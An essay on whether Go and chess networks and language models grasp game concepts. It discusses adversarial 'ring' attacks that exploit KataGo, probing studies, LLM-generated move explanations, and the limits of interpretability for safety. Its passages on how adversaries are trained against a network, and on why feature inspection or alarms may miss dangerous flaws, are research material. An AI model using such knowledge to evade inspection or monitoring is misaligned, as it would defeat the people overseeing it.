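AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol came in their fourth game. On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Demis Hassabis posted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. He said this estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of poor moves and eventually resigned.

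This is much weaker evidence for the sceptic than the rings. It was a single fight, and many professionals had not expected Lee's move either. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000, much the same as for its own move 37, so its search had probably spent little time on the replies. AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, which may explain its poor moves afterwards. When every line looks lost, such a program may choose moves that work only if the opponent overlooks an obvious answer.

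### Ladders

A ladder begins when a group has one liberty left. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats one step further along the diagonal, and the chase can cross the whole board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group. If it runs into one of the defender's stones, the group escapes and the attacker's stones are full of weaknesses. People can look along the diagonal to see what is at the end, instead of working through dozens of moves.

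AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. Wang and colleagues report that many programs still misjudge them, even when they simulate thousands of lines per move. Wu worked around this by writing separate code that finds ladders and marks the stones in the network's input. In *A new run of KataGo released*, which he posted as lightvector, he explains that the network must still learn how to use this information, though it doesn't learn to detect ladders itself. In Brandom's terms, the network learned in training the consequences of a label that Wu had supplied.

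A program that gets some ladders right and others wrong may have learned many separate cases instead of the pattern that people see. Or it may have learned the pattern but have trouble applying it over long distances. A person who understands ladders can make the same mistake by misjudging a diagonal across a crowded board.

### A chess network on an unfamiliar board

Chess960 is a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. Memorised openings are useless, but the same strategic ideas apply. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays standard chess without search at a rating of about 2,750. In Chess960, it plays closer to amateur level.

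The team chose six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). They trained three kinds of probe on standard positions that experts had labelled, then tested the probes on 240 labelled positions from Chess960 games.

The probes did worse on Chess960 for every concept. The abstract gives a drop of 10–20%, but the reported accuracies fall by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, 7.6 on average. Accuracy also fell with depth, from as much as 85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers become increasingly alien.

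The probes only weakly support this. A probe trained on standard chess can pick up patterns specific to standard chess, so the errors may come from the probe rather than the network. Even with all 240 positions, chance alone will typically shift an accuracy of 75% by nearly three percentage points. Later layers may also drop information no longer needed to choose a move, as AlphaZero's may do with threats.

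The collapse in playing strength is better evidence for the sceptic. Human grandmasters also can't rely on their opening knowledge in Chess960, but they don't start playing like amateurs. Since the concepts remained fairly readable while the play collapsed, the network may represent an outpost on an unfamiliar board without being able to use it well.

### Illusions and other human errors

People sometimes misapply concepts they have. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Nobody infers that people who see the illusion lack the concept of length. KataGo's error resembles an illusion in that a specific pattern, the ring, triggers it.

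However, people can check the lines with a ruler and will then trust the measurement. KataGo's closest equivalent is its search. Wang's team took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With about 300 times as much search, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost while simulating a million lines per move, it still chose a losing move after simulating a billion.

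Another reply is that nobody has searched for human blind spots as thoroughly as for those of networks. Researchers can freeze a network and train an adversary against it for months. If they could do the same with a grandmaster, they might find positions that fool every professional. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why KataGo fails at something so easy for people. Tseng and colleagues say amateurs can defend against these attacks virtually every time.

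Failures on problems that people also find hard are weaker evidence that a program lacks the concept. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a classical Go problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which almost all earlier programs failed to solve because of its strange shapes. Human experts haven't fully settled it either.

Further training may also fix these failures. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and the repairs have already made attacks harder. The original adversary won 97% of its games after about 2,200 GPU-days of training. The adversary for the May 2024 network took about 3,700 GPU-days to train and won 75% with KataGo searching the same amount. But if more training eventually works, it will show only that the later network has the concept, not that the earlier one did.

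### Errors that would settle the question

According to a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo may either "almost" have the relevant concepts, with one or two bugs that training could remove, or have "a huge field of miscalibrations" that attackers can keep exploiting.

If KataGo has the concept and misapplies it to rings, it should evaluate the same group much more accurately once the ring is broken. The experiments with one or two changed stones suggest that it does. Its moves should also be consistent with its win estimates. A network that wrongly evaluates a ring as safe should leave it undefended and also estimate a high chance of winning, which is what KataGo does. A network with only separate habits might defend the ring while still estimating a high chance of winning. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because KataGo's search uses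 the win estimates to choose moves, so the two will tend to agree anyway.

The best evidence would come from correcting the error. If one faulty step makes the network misjudge all rings, repairing that step should help with every kind of ring. A person who understands why one ring is in danger doesn't need a separate lesson for a ring with different stones inside. KataGo's training improved its handling of familiar rings but left it vulnerable to new ones, which is closer to what one would expect from Patchwork, the imagined network with a separate detector for each shape. The sceptic therefore has good reason to say that KataGo's concept of a living group is narrower than a person's, but not that it has none.

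Researchers could measure this more precisely by generating rings of many sizes, positions and interiors, training KataGo on half of the types and testing it on the rest. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attack that picks the legal moves that most mislead a probe for the board state. Researchers could adapt this attack to Go by targeting a probe for dead groups. If KataGo relies on the information that the probe reads, its play should go wrong in the positions that mislead the probe.

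Such tests would also have to check why a program succeeds. At one stage of the adversary's training, an early version of KataGo lost less often than later versions. Wang's team think this was only because it made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, not because it detected the danger any better. Beginners also make unnecessary defensive moves, and some happen to save a group they didn't know was in trouble.

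## Whether a verbal explanation shows knowledge of the game

When asked about the move, a beginner who saves a group by luck will often reveal that it was luck. Nobody can question KataGo or AlphaGo this way, but language models will explain almost any move, and a few now play well. We can therefore use them to test the view that having a concept requires being able to state it. If stating reasons is what matters, a system that states them fluently should count as having the concepts, unless something is wrong with the reasons.

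### Turning an explanation into something testable

The explanation "This puts your opponent's king under pressure" sounds sensible after many chess moves, including bad ones. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, devised a way to check such claims. They asked language models to compare the best move in a position with a weaker one and to write each idea about the difference as a motif, a short program that examines a board and answers true or false. A good motif is true of boards that result from the best move and false of those that result from the weaker one.

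The chess program Stockfish chose the moves. The 100 test positions came from master games, and in each the best move gave an advantage of roughly one pawn, while the alternative was worse by at least three quarters of a pawn. Stockfish then played out several plausible continuations of both moves. The models saw four boards from each side, so they didn't have to calculate anything themselves. Press and Golubev tested the motifs on 24 other boards:

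- eight positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage
- eight negatives, which follow the weaker move
- eight nearby negatives, which begin like a positive but include a later mistake that loses the advantage

A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups.

In one position, the best move captures on d4 with a pawn and the weaker one captures on b5 with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the example boards, but it explains little about why either side is winning. In a nearby negative, the pawn is still on d6 although the advantage has gone, so the motif wrongly classifies the board as a positive. Suppose the motif classifies all eight positives and seven of the eight negatives correctly, but gets every nearby negative wrong. Its accuracies are then 100%, 87.5% and 0%, and the 0% makes its score zero, whereas an average would have given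 it 62.5%.

### What the models came up with

When asked directly, the models mostly named accidental features of the board. One motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. One from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Both motifs fitted the example boards but also fitted every nearby negative, and both scored zero. There were exceptions, such as an Opus 5 motif that scored 87.5%. It required an advanced white pawn and no black bishop or knight in White's half of the board.

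Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, builds up a stock of motifs over 100 rounds. In each round, a language model proposes a motif, and a program tests it on 100,000 positions in which the player to move is clearly ahead and 100,000 in which that player is clearly behind. Being ahead in material, for example, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely repeat a better one. To explain a particular move, the program picks motifs that combine a large gap with a good fit to the eight example boards.

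| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
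| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |

BinProp raised every score in chess and Go, although DeepSeek's gain in chess could be due to chance. KataGo replaced Stockfish for Go. Some of the motifs that models proposed directly were as shallow as those in chess, such as one from Qwen that looks for three black stones on a fixed stretch of the board. One of BinProp's motifs checks which side has more stones in danger, meaning stones in groups with two or fewer liberties, which any Go player would recognise as relevant. BinProp also helped all eight models in shogi, but in draughts it lowered Fable 5's score from 35.5% to 24.1%.

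BinProp has the advantage of 200,000 positions already evaluated by an engine, but feedback from those positions may matter less than expected. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed motifs without feedback. Checking motifs against the example boards clearly helped. Without that check, Qwen's score fell from about 18% to under 2%.

A program that answered at random on every board would score about 35% on average, which is higher than any score in the table. This is because the worst of three groups of eight random answers typically contains about three correct ones. Motifs can score below this level because they tend to give similar boards the same answer, so a motif that is wrong about one nearby negative is often wrong about most of them. The measure is therefore useful for exposing shallow motifs, but a motif could also score higher merely because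 its answers vary more from board to board.

Other evidence suggests that the scores do reflect something about chess. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets tended to match Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, also compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 answers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%. That range includes 50%, so the preference could be chance. On questions where the players were unanimous, the figure rose to 74.6%, but that interval also includes 50%. The evidence that the scores match players' preferences was slightly clearer. On unanimous questions, players chose the higher-scoring explanation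 77.5% of the time, with an interval from 52.9% to 95.2%. Even masters often differed about which explanation was better, and any two who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time.

### A true explanation and the player's reason

None of this shows why Stockfish chose a move, because BinProp never examines the inside of the engine. Press and Golubev say their score measures whether ideas distinguish good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". A script and another language model later turn the motifs into sentences, but these sentences play no part in the score.

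An explanation of why a move is good can be correct without being the player's reason for choosing it. A chess move may be good because it leaves the opponent's bishop trapped behind its own pawns, even though the player chose it to avoid a draw and never noticed the bishop. The actual reason can also be something no sensible commentator would mention, such as the irrelevant pawn on g2 that made a Leela network less likely to choose a checkmate.

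Using a network's internal states doesn't guarantee a better score either. An earlier method, Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, uses probes to read 21 concepts from a Leela network and bases its commentary on the top five. With Fable 5 as the writer, it scored 5.1%, compared with 29.6% for BinProp, which reads nothing from any game network. But Stockfish had chosen the moves, so a probe of Leela could not have revealed the reasons for them.

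It therefore matters who or what gives the explanation. Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to move 37 and found three motifs that hold after AlphaGo's move but not after three alternatives suggested by KataGo. Like the explanation AlphaGo's developers attempted while they watched the game, this one comes from outside AlphaGo, in this case from another system. If it helps a player see why the move works, that would be evidence that the language model knows something about Go, but AlphaGo would still not have stated anything.

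### Systems that explain their own moves

Dharna and colleagues write that learning from superhuman models has become easier because models can now justify their actions in English. They cite *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, in which Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, LoGos, to play Go by reasoning in words. LoGos reasoned in Chinese, which the paper translates. It first learned from ten million positions with KataGo's analysis in a fixed template, and from 100,000 comments on games. Further training rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurately estimating the chance of winning.

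On 1,000 test positions, 88.6% of LoGos's moves were among KataGo's candidate moves. A version of KataGo that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%. The test is lenient, since a version that imitates beginners scored 67.4%. LoGos also played worse as games got longer. Adding a diagram of the board to its input largely fixed this.

LoGos's explanations were much less reliable than its moves. Amateur players judged 226 answers and accepted 218 of the moves but only 125 of the explanations. In 37 cases the move was right and the explanation was wrong. Some of the errors were only in naming. For example, LoGos correctly chose D17 but called it a star point, when the star point is the neighbouring D16.

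A different answer, which Ma and colleagues present as a success, has a more serious problem. In choosing White's first move, LoGos considered three points and gave White a 52.3% chance of winning with each. It chose D4, partly because this followed the principle "corners first, then sides". But that principle can't explain why LoGos chose D4 over D3, because it had just cited the same principle in favour of D3.

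Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the stated reasons produced the moves. When they replaced the written analyses in the first stage of training with bare moves, a smaller version of LoGos stayed below 50% on the test, instead of reaching 88%. Learning to analyse in words evidently helped it play, but this doesn't show that a particular reason led to a particular move. A direct test would be to edit the analysis before LoGos names its move, for instance by swapping the winning chances it gives for two moves, and see whether its choice changes.

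*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) came closer to such a test, but with much weaker players. GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles and found the right move only about 8% of the time. Parfenova removed mentions of the chosen move from each explanation and asked other models to guess it. On 50 of the puzzles, Meta's Llama 3.3 guessed correctly 4.7% of the time from the board alone and 7.3% with the edited explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With the unedited explanation, which usually revealed the move, it guessed correctly 68% of the time.

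With two of three styles of explanation, adding an explanation from a different puzzle made a model less likely to rank the correct move among its top three. These results suggest that the explanations contained little that was specific to the decision. But the guessing models were poor at chess and may have missed reasons that a strong player would have followed. Parfenova also points out that recovering a move from an explanation doesn't show what caused the move.

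*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system made by connecting a language model to the internal layers of a Leela network. Over 32 games, its rating on the chess site Lichess was estimated at 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 2,071. But when Sol graded explanations for how well they used chess concepts, QUEEN averaged 2.76 out of 5 and Sol itself 3.61. Sol may have favoured its own style, but it also gave 3.30 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also a much weaker player than QUEEN.

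Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose its own move first and produce the reasons afterwards.

QUEEN remains weaker than the Leela network it draws on. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap a form of "verbalization debt", a term from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) for the performance lost when a language model receives a chess network's output as text instead of as internal states. In that paper, the version that received text did not improve during training on two tasks, one of which was writing commentary. Some of what a chess network knows may therefore be hard to put into words, though a fuller text might have reduced the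 loss.

### Would a good explanation count?

A defender of the statable view can welcome most of these results. Brandom requires a concept user to know what follows from a claim and what would count against it, so fluent prose about chess isn't enough. If a model justifies a move by where White's queen stands, but the queen would stand on the same square after a mistake, the model has shown a poor grasp of what makes the move good. If a model's explanations held up in new positions, and it withdrew them when someone showed that they didn't apply, the defender would say that it had the concepts.

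The defender also doesn't have to show that the explanation caused the move. For Sellars and Brandom, a master who plays a move by feel and finds a sound justification afterwards still has the concepts used in the justification, and the same would be true of a language model.

I think this reply is good, but it makes a bad explanation weaker evidence than it first appears. Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% when it had 100 attempts at finding motifs, so it could produce better ideas than its first answers suggested. Writing an idea as a program that must be right about 24 boards is an unusual task, and nobody has measured how well titled players do it.

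QUEEN is a harder case for the view that the quality of an explanation shows how well a system grasps the concepts. On that view, Sol grasps chess better than QUEEN, even though, based on their ratings, QUEEN would score about 97% against Sol. A defender could say that QUEEN's extra strength isn't conceptual, just as the view already has to say that a master's move that merely "felt right" isn't.

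A player who wants to improve may need only a true explanation, whoever provides it. But an engineer who wants to predict which group KataGo will misjudge next has to know what KataGo responds to, and even an excellent commentary by another system may not reveal that.

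## Whether interpretability needs all of a network's knowledge extracted

Knowing KataGo's weak points might be enough for that engineer. Daniel Filan's much more demanding challenge, from 2021, was to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan was concerned about safety, because many people are trying to build AI with human-level general intelligence. Filan argued that avoiding disaster requires understanding the computations inside neural networks, which people mostly don't understand. Working out in the abstract what understanding is seemed too hard, so Filan proposed a concrete case. Go programs plan ahead, so explaining one takes more than finding detectors for visual patterns.

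The challenge applies to whichever program is currently the best. Understanding one that was the best at some point after the challenge began earns a silver medal. Whoever succeeds should be able to predict how the program will respond to a new strategy, such as mimicking its moves, without trying it out. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying its numbers.

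The ring attack on KataGo, published the following year, is the kind of strategy the first test is about. Anyone who had passed the test would have known in advance that KataGo misjudges rings.

### Objections to the challenge

Many who replied to Filan were sceptical. Some complained that nobody had defined "know". One pointed out that people can move their arms but couldn't build an arm, and thought that a Go program "knows" how to play only in that sense. Filan accepted that finding a definition was part of the challenge. Unclear cases needn't prevent progress, since another participant was willing to say that programs know who is likely to win in typical positions and whether a move kills a group.

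The word "everything" is a bigger problem. One participant proposed that knowing something means having a model from which it can be "fairly easily extracted". Under that definition, more counts as known as more effort is allowed, so "everything" has no clear limit until somebody says how much effort counts as fairly easy.

Another participant suggested using the Brier score to measure how well a person predicts the program's moves. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a move an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the program plays it and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The rules would have to forbid running a copy of the program or tracing through its code by hand. Even then, to predict perfectly, a person would have to play at least as well as the program and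 reproduce its mistakes. Someone could understand KataGo's trouble with rings completely and still fail, because they couldn't guess which of two equally good moves it would choose.

Another worry is that much of what a network knows may not consist of propositions. One participant compared the challenge to writing down an athlete's instincts, and suspected that Filan wanted to revive the hand-written rules of early AI. Another thought the program might rely on something like a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no simpler reason for the weights than that they predict the winner. Filan replied that the propositions could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". That makes the challenge possible in principle but weakens it too much, because Thompson's chess table amounts to a long list of such statements, without any ideas behind them.

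Some of the knowledge may also be accidental. A second program trained with the same design but different random starting weights might be just as strong and still choose different moves in many positions. No principle explains those differences, so reproducing them would require copying the weights. If "just like the original" means move for move, this is a decisive objection to Filan's second test. But Filan said an inexact description would do if it captured the relevant details, and serious weaknesses may not depend on such accidents. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the open-source Go program Leela Zero, David Wu reports seeing the same misjudgements in all four independently trained AlphaZero-type programs he tested.

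The last objection is that no general method can predict what a long computation will produce without running it. Filan answered that the challenge concerns only one program, and that contestants may use their own computer programs. Even so, nobody is likely to predict the exact move KataGo will choose after simulating millions of lines. Predicting a general tendency is easier, as a small example from the Leela Zero study shows. From the network's weights, the researchers learned that it uses the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass. They also noticed that activity in the third row from the bottom should make passing slightly more probable. They therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with attractive moves in that row than in the same position rotated. The probability was two to three times as high. A Go expert would have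 had no reason to expect this, because rotating the board makes no difference to the game.

### One ladder in four

The same study shows how much work a small part of Filan's challenge involves. Leela Zero closely follows the design of AlphaGo Zero and has about 47 million weights. To study how it judges ladders, the researchers made 50 pairs of positions. In each pair, only one position had a stone further along the diagonal that would rescue the fleeing group. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it.

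The researchers then copied activations from the positions with the stone into those without it, and measured

effect = (patched − without stone) / (with stone − without stone)

where each term is the average logarithm of the move's probability. Copying a single channel in the first five layers, only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. An effect of that size lowers the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. It would be hard to find a more readable judgement in a network of this size.

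The rest was much less clear. The researchers found 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the judgement, but together they reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect. The computation in the later layers was so spread out that the researchers gave up on describing it fully, because they thought a full description would be enormous and not very meaningful. They also studied ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions, and the network handles the others separately. Since KataGo had already overtaken Leela Zero, even a complete account of Leela Zero would not have earned Filan's silver medal.

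Wu doubts that such networks have an exact method even for counting liberties. Strong players care more about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group than about the liberty count. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to make a preparatory move. Wu expects networks to track something like this by combining many rules of thumb that almost always work. If so, a full account of what the network knows about liberties would include every rule of thumb and every case where it fails.

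### A system that answers questions

One participant in Filan's discussion proposed the weaker goal of a system that would correctly explain any game, move, position or principle "as the bot understands it". Nobody would have to keep all of the program's knowledge in their head, so the amount of knowledge would matter less.

Somebody would still have to ask the right questions, and before 2022 few people would have thought to ask about rings. The goal is also too easy to meet if short answers are enough, since Thompson's table gives the correct answer to every question about who wins its ending. A useful system would have to give the program's own reasons, not just an answer that sounds right. The language model LoGos often chose a good move and explained it wrongly.

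### Listing the features and checking each one

Researchers wouldn't need to think of the right questions if they could list everything in the network. Some have proposed finding all of a network's features and checking whether each is safe. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that this plan depends on a doubtful view of how networks work. Smith is on Google DeepMind's interpretability team and works on the methods the essay criticises.

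Good evidence supports the weak hypothesis that networks represent many features as directions in the space of activations. The plan depends on a stronger hypothesis, that networks represent nearly everything this way and that people can understand each direction by itself. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of these directions would completely describe the network. Anthropic had already built a catalogue with room for 34 million features of a language model, and its researchers suspected that there might be orders of magnitude more features.

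Smith doubts that a longer catalogue always means a better understanding. Suppose a network recognises coloured shapes by combining one of three colour features with one of three shape features. These six features describe it completely. A larger catalogue might have nine entries, such as "red circle" and "blue square", and miss the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, the catalogue would have one entry for every example and be no better than Thompson's table. Some states may also make no sense on their own. For example, a counter of how often a program has repeated a step doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

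For safety, the biggest problem is knowledge that has no feature of its own. Dennett's example is a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, although this tendency isn't written anywhere in the program. In Smith's example, AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep rated it higher, but it doesn't represent the reasons anywhere. Smith's example is less worrying than it sounds, because engineers wrote the search and can inspect the lines of play it examined.

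Patchwork, the imagined network with ten separate detectors for groups in danger, is a better example. A catalogue would list ten detectors for ten shapes, but not the rule that Patchwork follows.

Inspection could miss a dangerous flaw in the same way. If Wu is right that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once, an inspector who checked the responsible features one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the error appears only when those features act together on a ring.

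Looking for features can show that something exists, as Jenner and colleagues did when they showed that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and Smith doesn't conclude that it is useless. But a catalogue of features can't prove that a network will never do something unless we know the catalogue is complete. One reader of the essay pointed out that we can't tell with current methods whether the strong hypothesis about directions is false, or whether it is true but many of the directions mean nothing to people. The plan to check every feature would fail in either case.

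A complete catalogue of the network would still leave out the rest of the program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that explanations of a network may not explain the system built around it. AlphaGo Zero owed much of its strength to search. They also argue that the right level of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee about a critical system needs a much more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly, and a maximally detailed explanation would include a lot of noise. This is a good reason to replace Filan's "everything" with whatever matters for a particular purpose.

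### New words for machine concepts

Some of the concepts that matter may have no human name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that such a concept may explain AlphaGo's move 37, and propose inventing words for concepts like it. A new word would also remind researchers that a machine's concept of a "good answer" may differ from theirs. Hewitt et al. are sceptical of exhaustive maps, and point out that biologists have mapped all the connections in a small worm's nervous system without gaining a meaningful understanding of it.

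Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents every word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored its own answers, and the team trained a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Gemma's average score for its answers was 3.8 out of 5 when the team asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

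For Hewitt and colleagues, a new word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to get the kind of answer they want. This tests control more than understanding, because a person could use the word correctly for years without learning what it means, like the owner of Brandom's "grivey" wand.

In a second study, the team asked the model what its new words meant. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a small Gemma model on words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering or very short ones. They put a series of questions about each word to the model, and a stronger model condensed its replies into a description. To check the description, they used it in a prompt in place of the word and calculated

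score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples used to train the word for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. Gemma offered "statement" as a synonym. Asking for "a statement answer" closed 86% of that gap, which corresponds to answers of about seven sentences.

| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
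|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The high scores for descriptions are surprising because nobody had trained the model to describe these words. But the researchers had chosen all seven concepts and already had names for them, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could describe a concept that people lack.

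A description can also pass this test without helping anyone understand the word. In an earlier trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also made answers from Gemini, another Google model, much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so the test measures how a phrase affects a model, not what a person would learn from it.

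### Models that teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach its user, keeping track of what the user knows and offering help without waiting for the right question. They want to test what people learn. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk, teaching a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" through conversation and puzzles designed for that player.

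Researchers would measure success by asking the pupil to predict how the machine's concept applies to new positions, then comparing the predictions with the machine's own answers. Unlike the grandmasters' final puzzles, this test could include positions where the concept doesn't apply. When the machine can't supply correct answers, Kim and colleagues would use practical results instead, such as a rise in the pupil's Elo rating. A higher rating is weaker evidence, since the pupil might have improved through practice alone.

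This proposal has no experimental results yet. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour and that their approach is a poor choice for a model that may be deceptive. They add that models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. They suggest, among other things, changing a model's internal states while it explains itself and checking whether the explanation fits what happens. Researchers would have to find the relevant states first, so teaching can't fully replace looking inside the network.

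### What is lost when extraction fails

Internal states that nobody can extract could still cause AlphaGo's moves, and an engineer would need to know about them. This holds even if people define a concept as something extractable, which would mean that these states aren't concepts.

If a system can't state a concept, researchers lose a convenient source of suggestions, and the question-answering system becomes harder to build. The loss is fairly small, because they found Leela's look-ahead and its feature for squares protected by a rook in networks that have no language.

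A concept that researchers can't *read* is a much bigger problem. They might notice its effects by testing the system, as happened with KataGo's rings, but they couldn't work out where else it would matter by examining the network. Searching the network and finding nothing dangerous would be weak evidence that nothing dangerous was there. They would have to depend on adversarial tests, checks on the system's results and limits on what it may do, none of which can guarantee good behaviour in every situation.

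Researchers may also find a concept that they can't teach to anyone, including themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call machine concepts "alien" if people can't grasp them even with good explanations. They argue that if most of what matters in a network is alien, interpretability will face obstacles it can't overcome. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is their name for the hope that most of what matters is not alien, and they offer no proof of it.

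Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for modest purposes. By their own criteria, a pattern of activations represents something if the pattern carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and inserting the pattern elsewhere can make the network mistake one thing for another. None of this requires people to understand what the pattern represents. Researchers could suppress an alien state that tends to precede disasters, or set off an alarm whenever it becomes active. But the people who heard the alarm would be much like the operators at the Dutch steel mill, who couldn't tell when to intervene.
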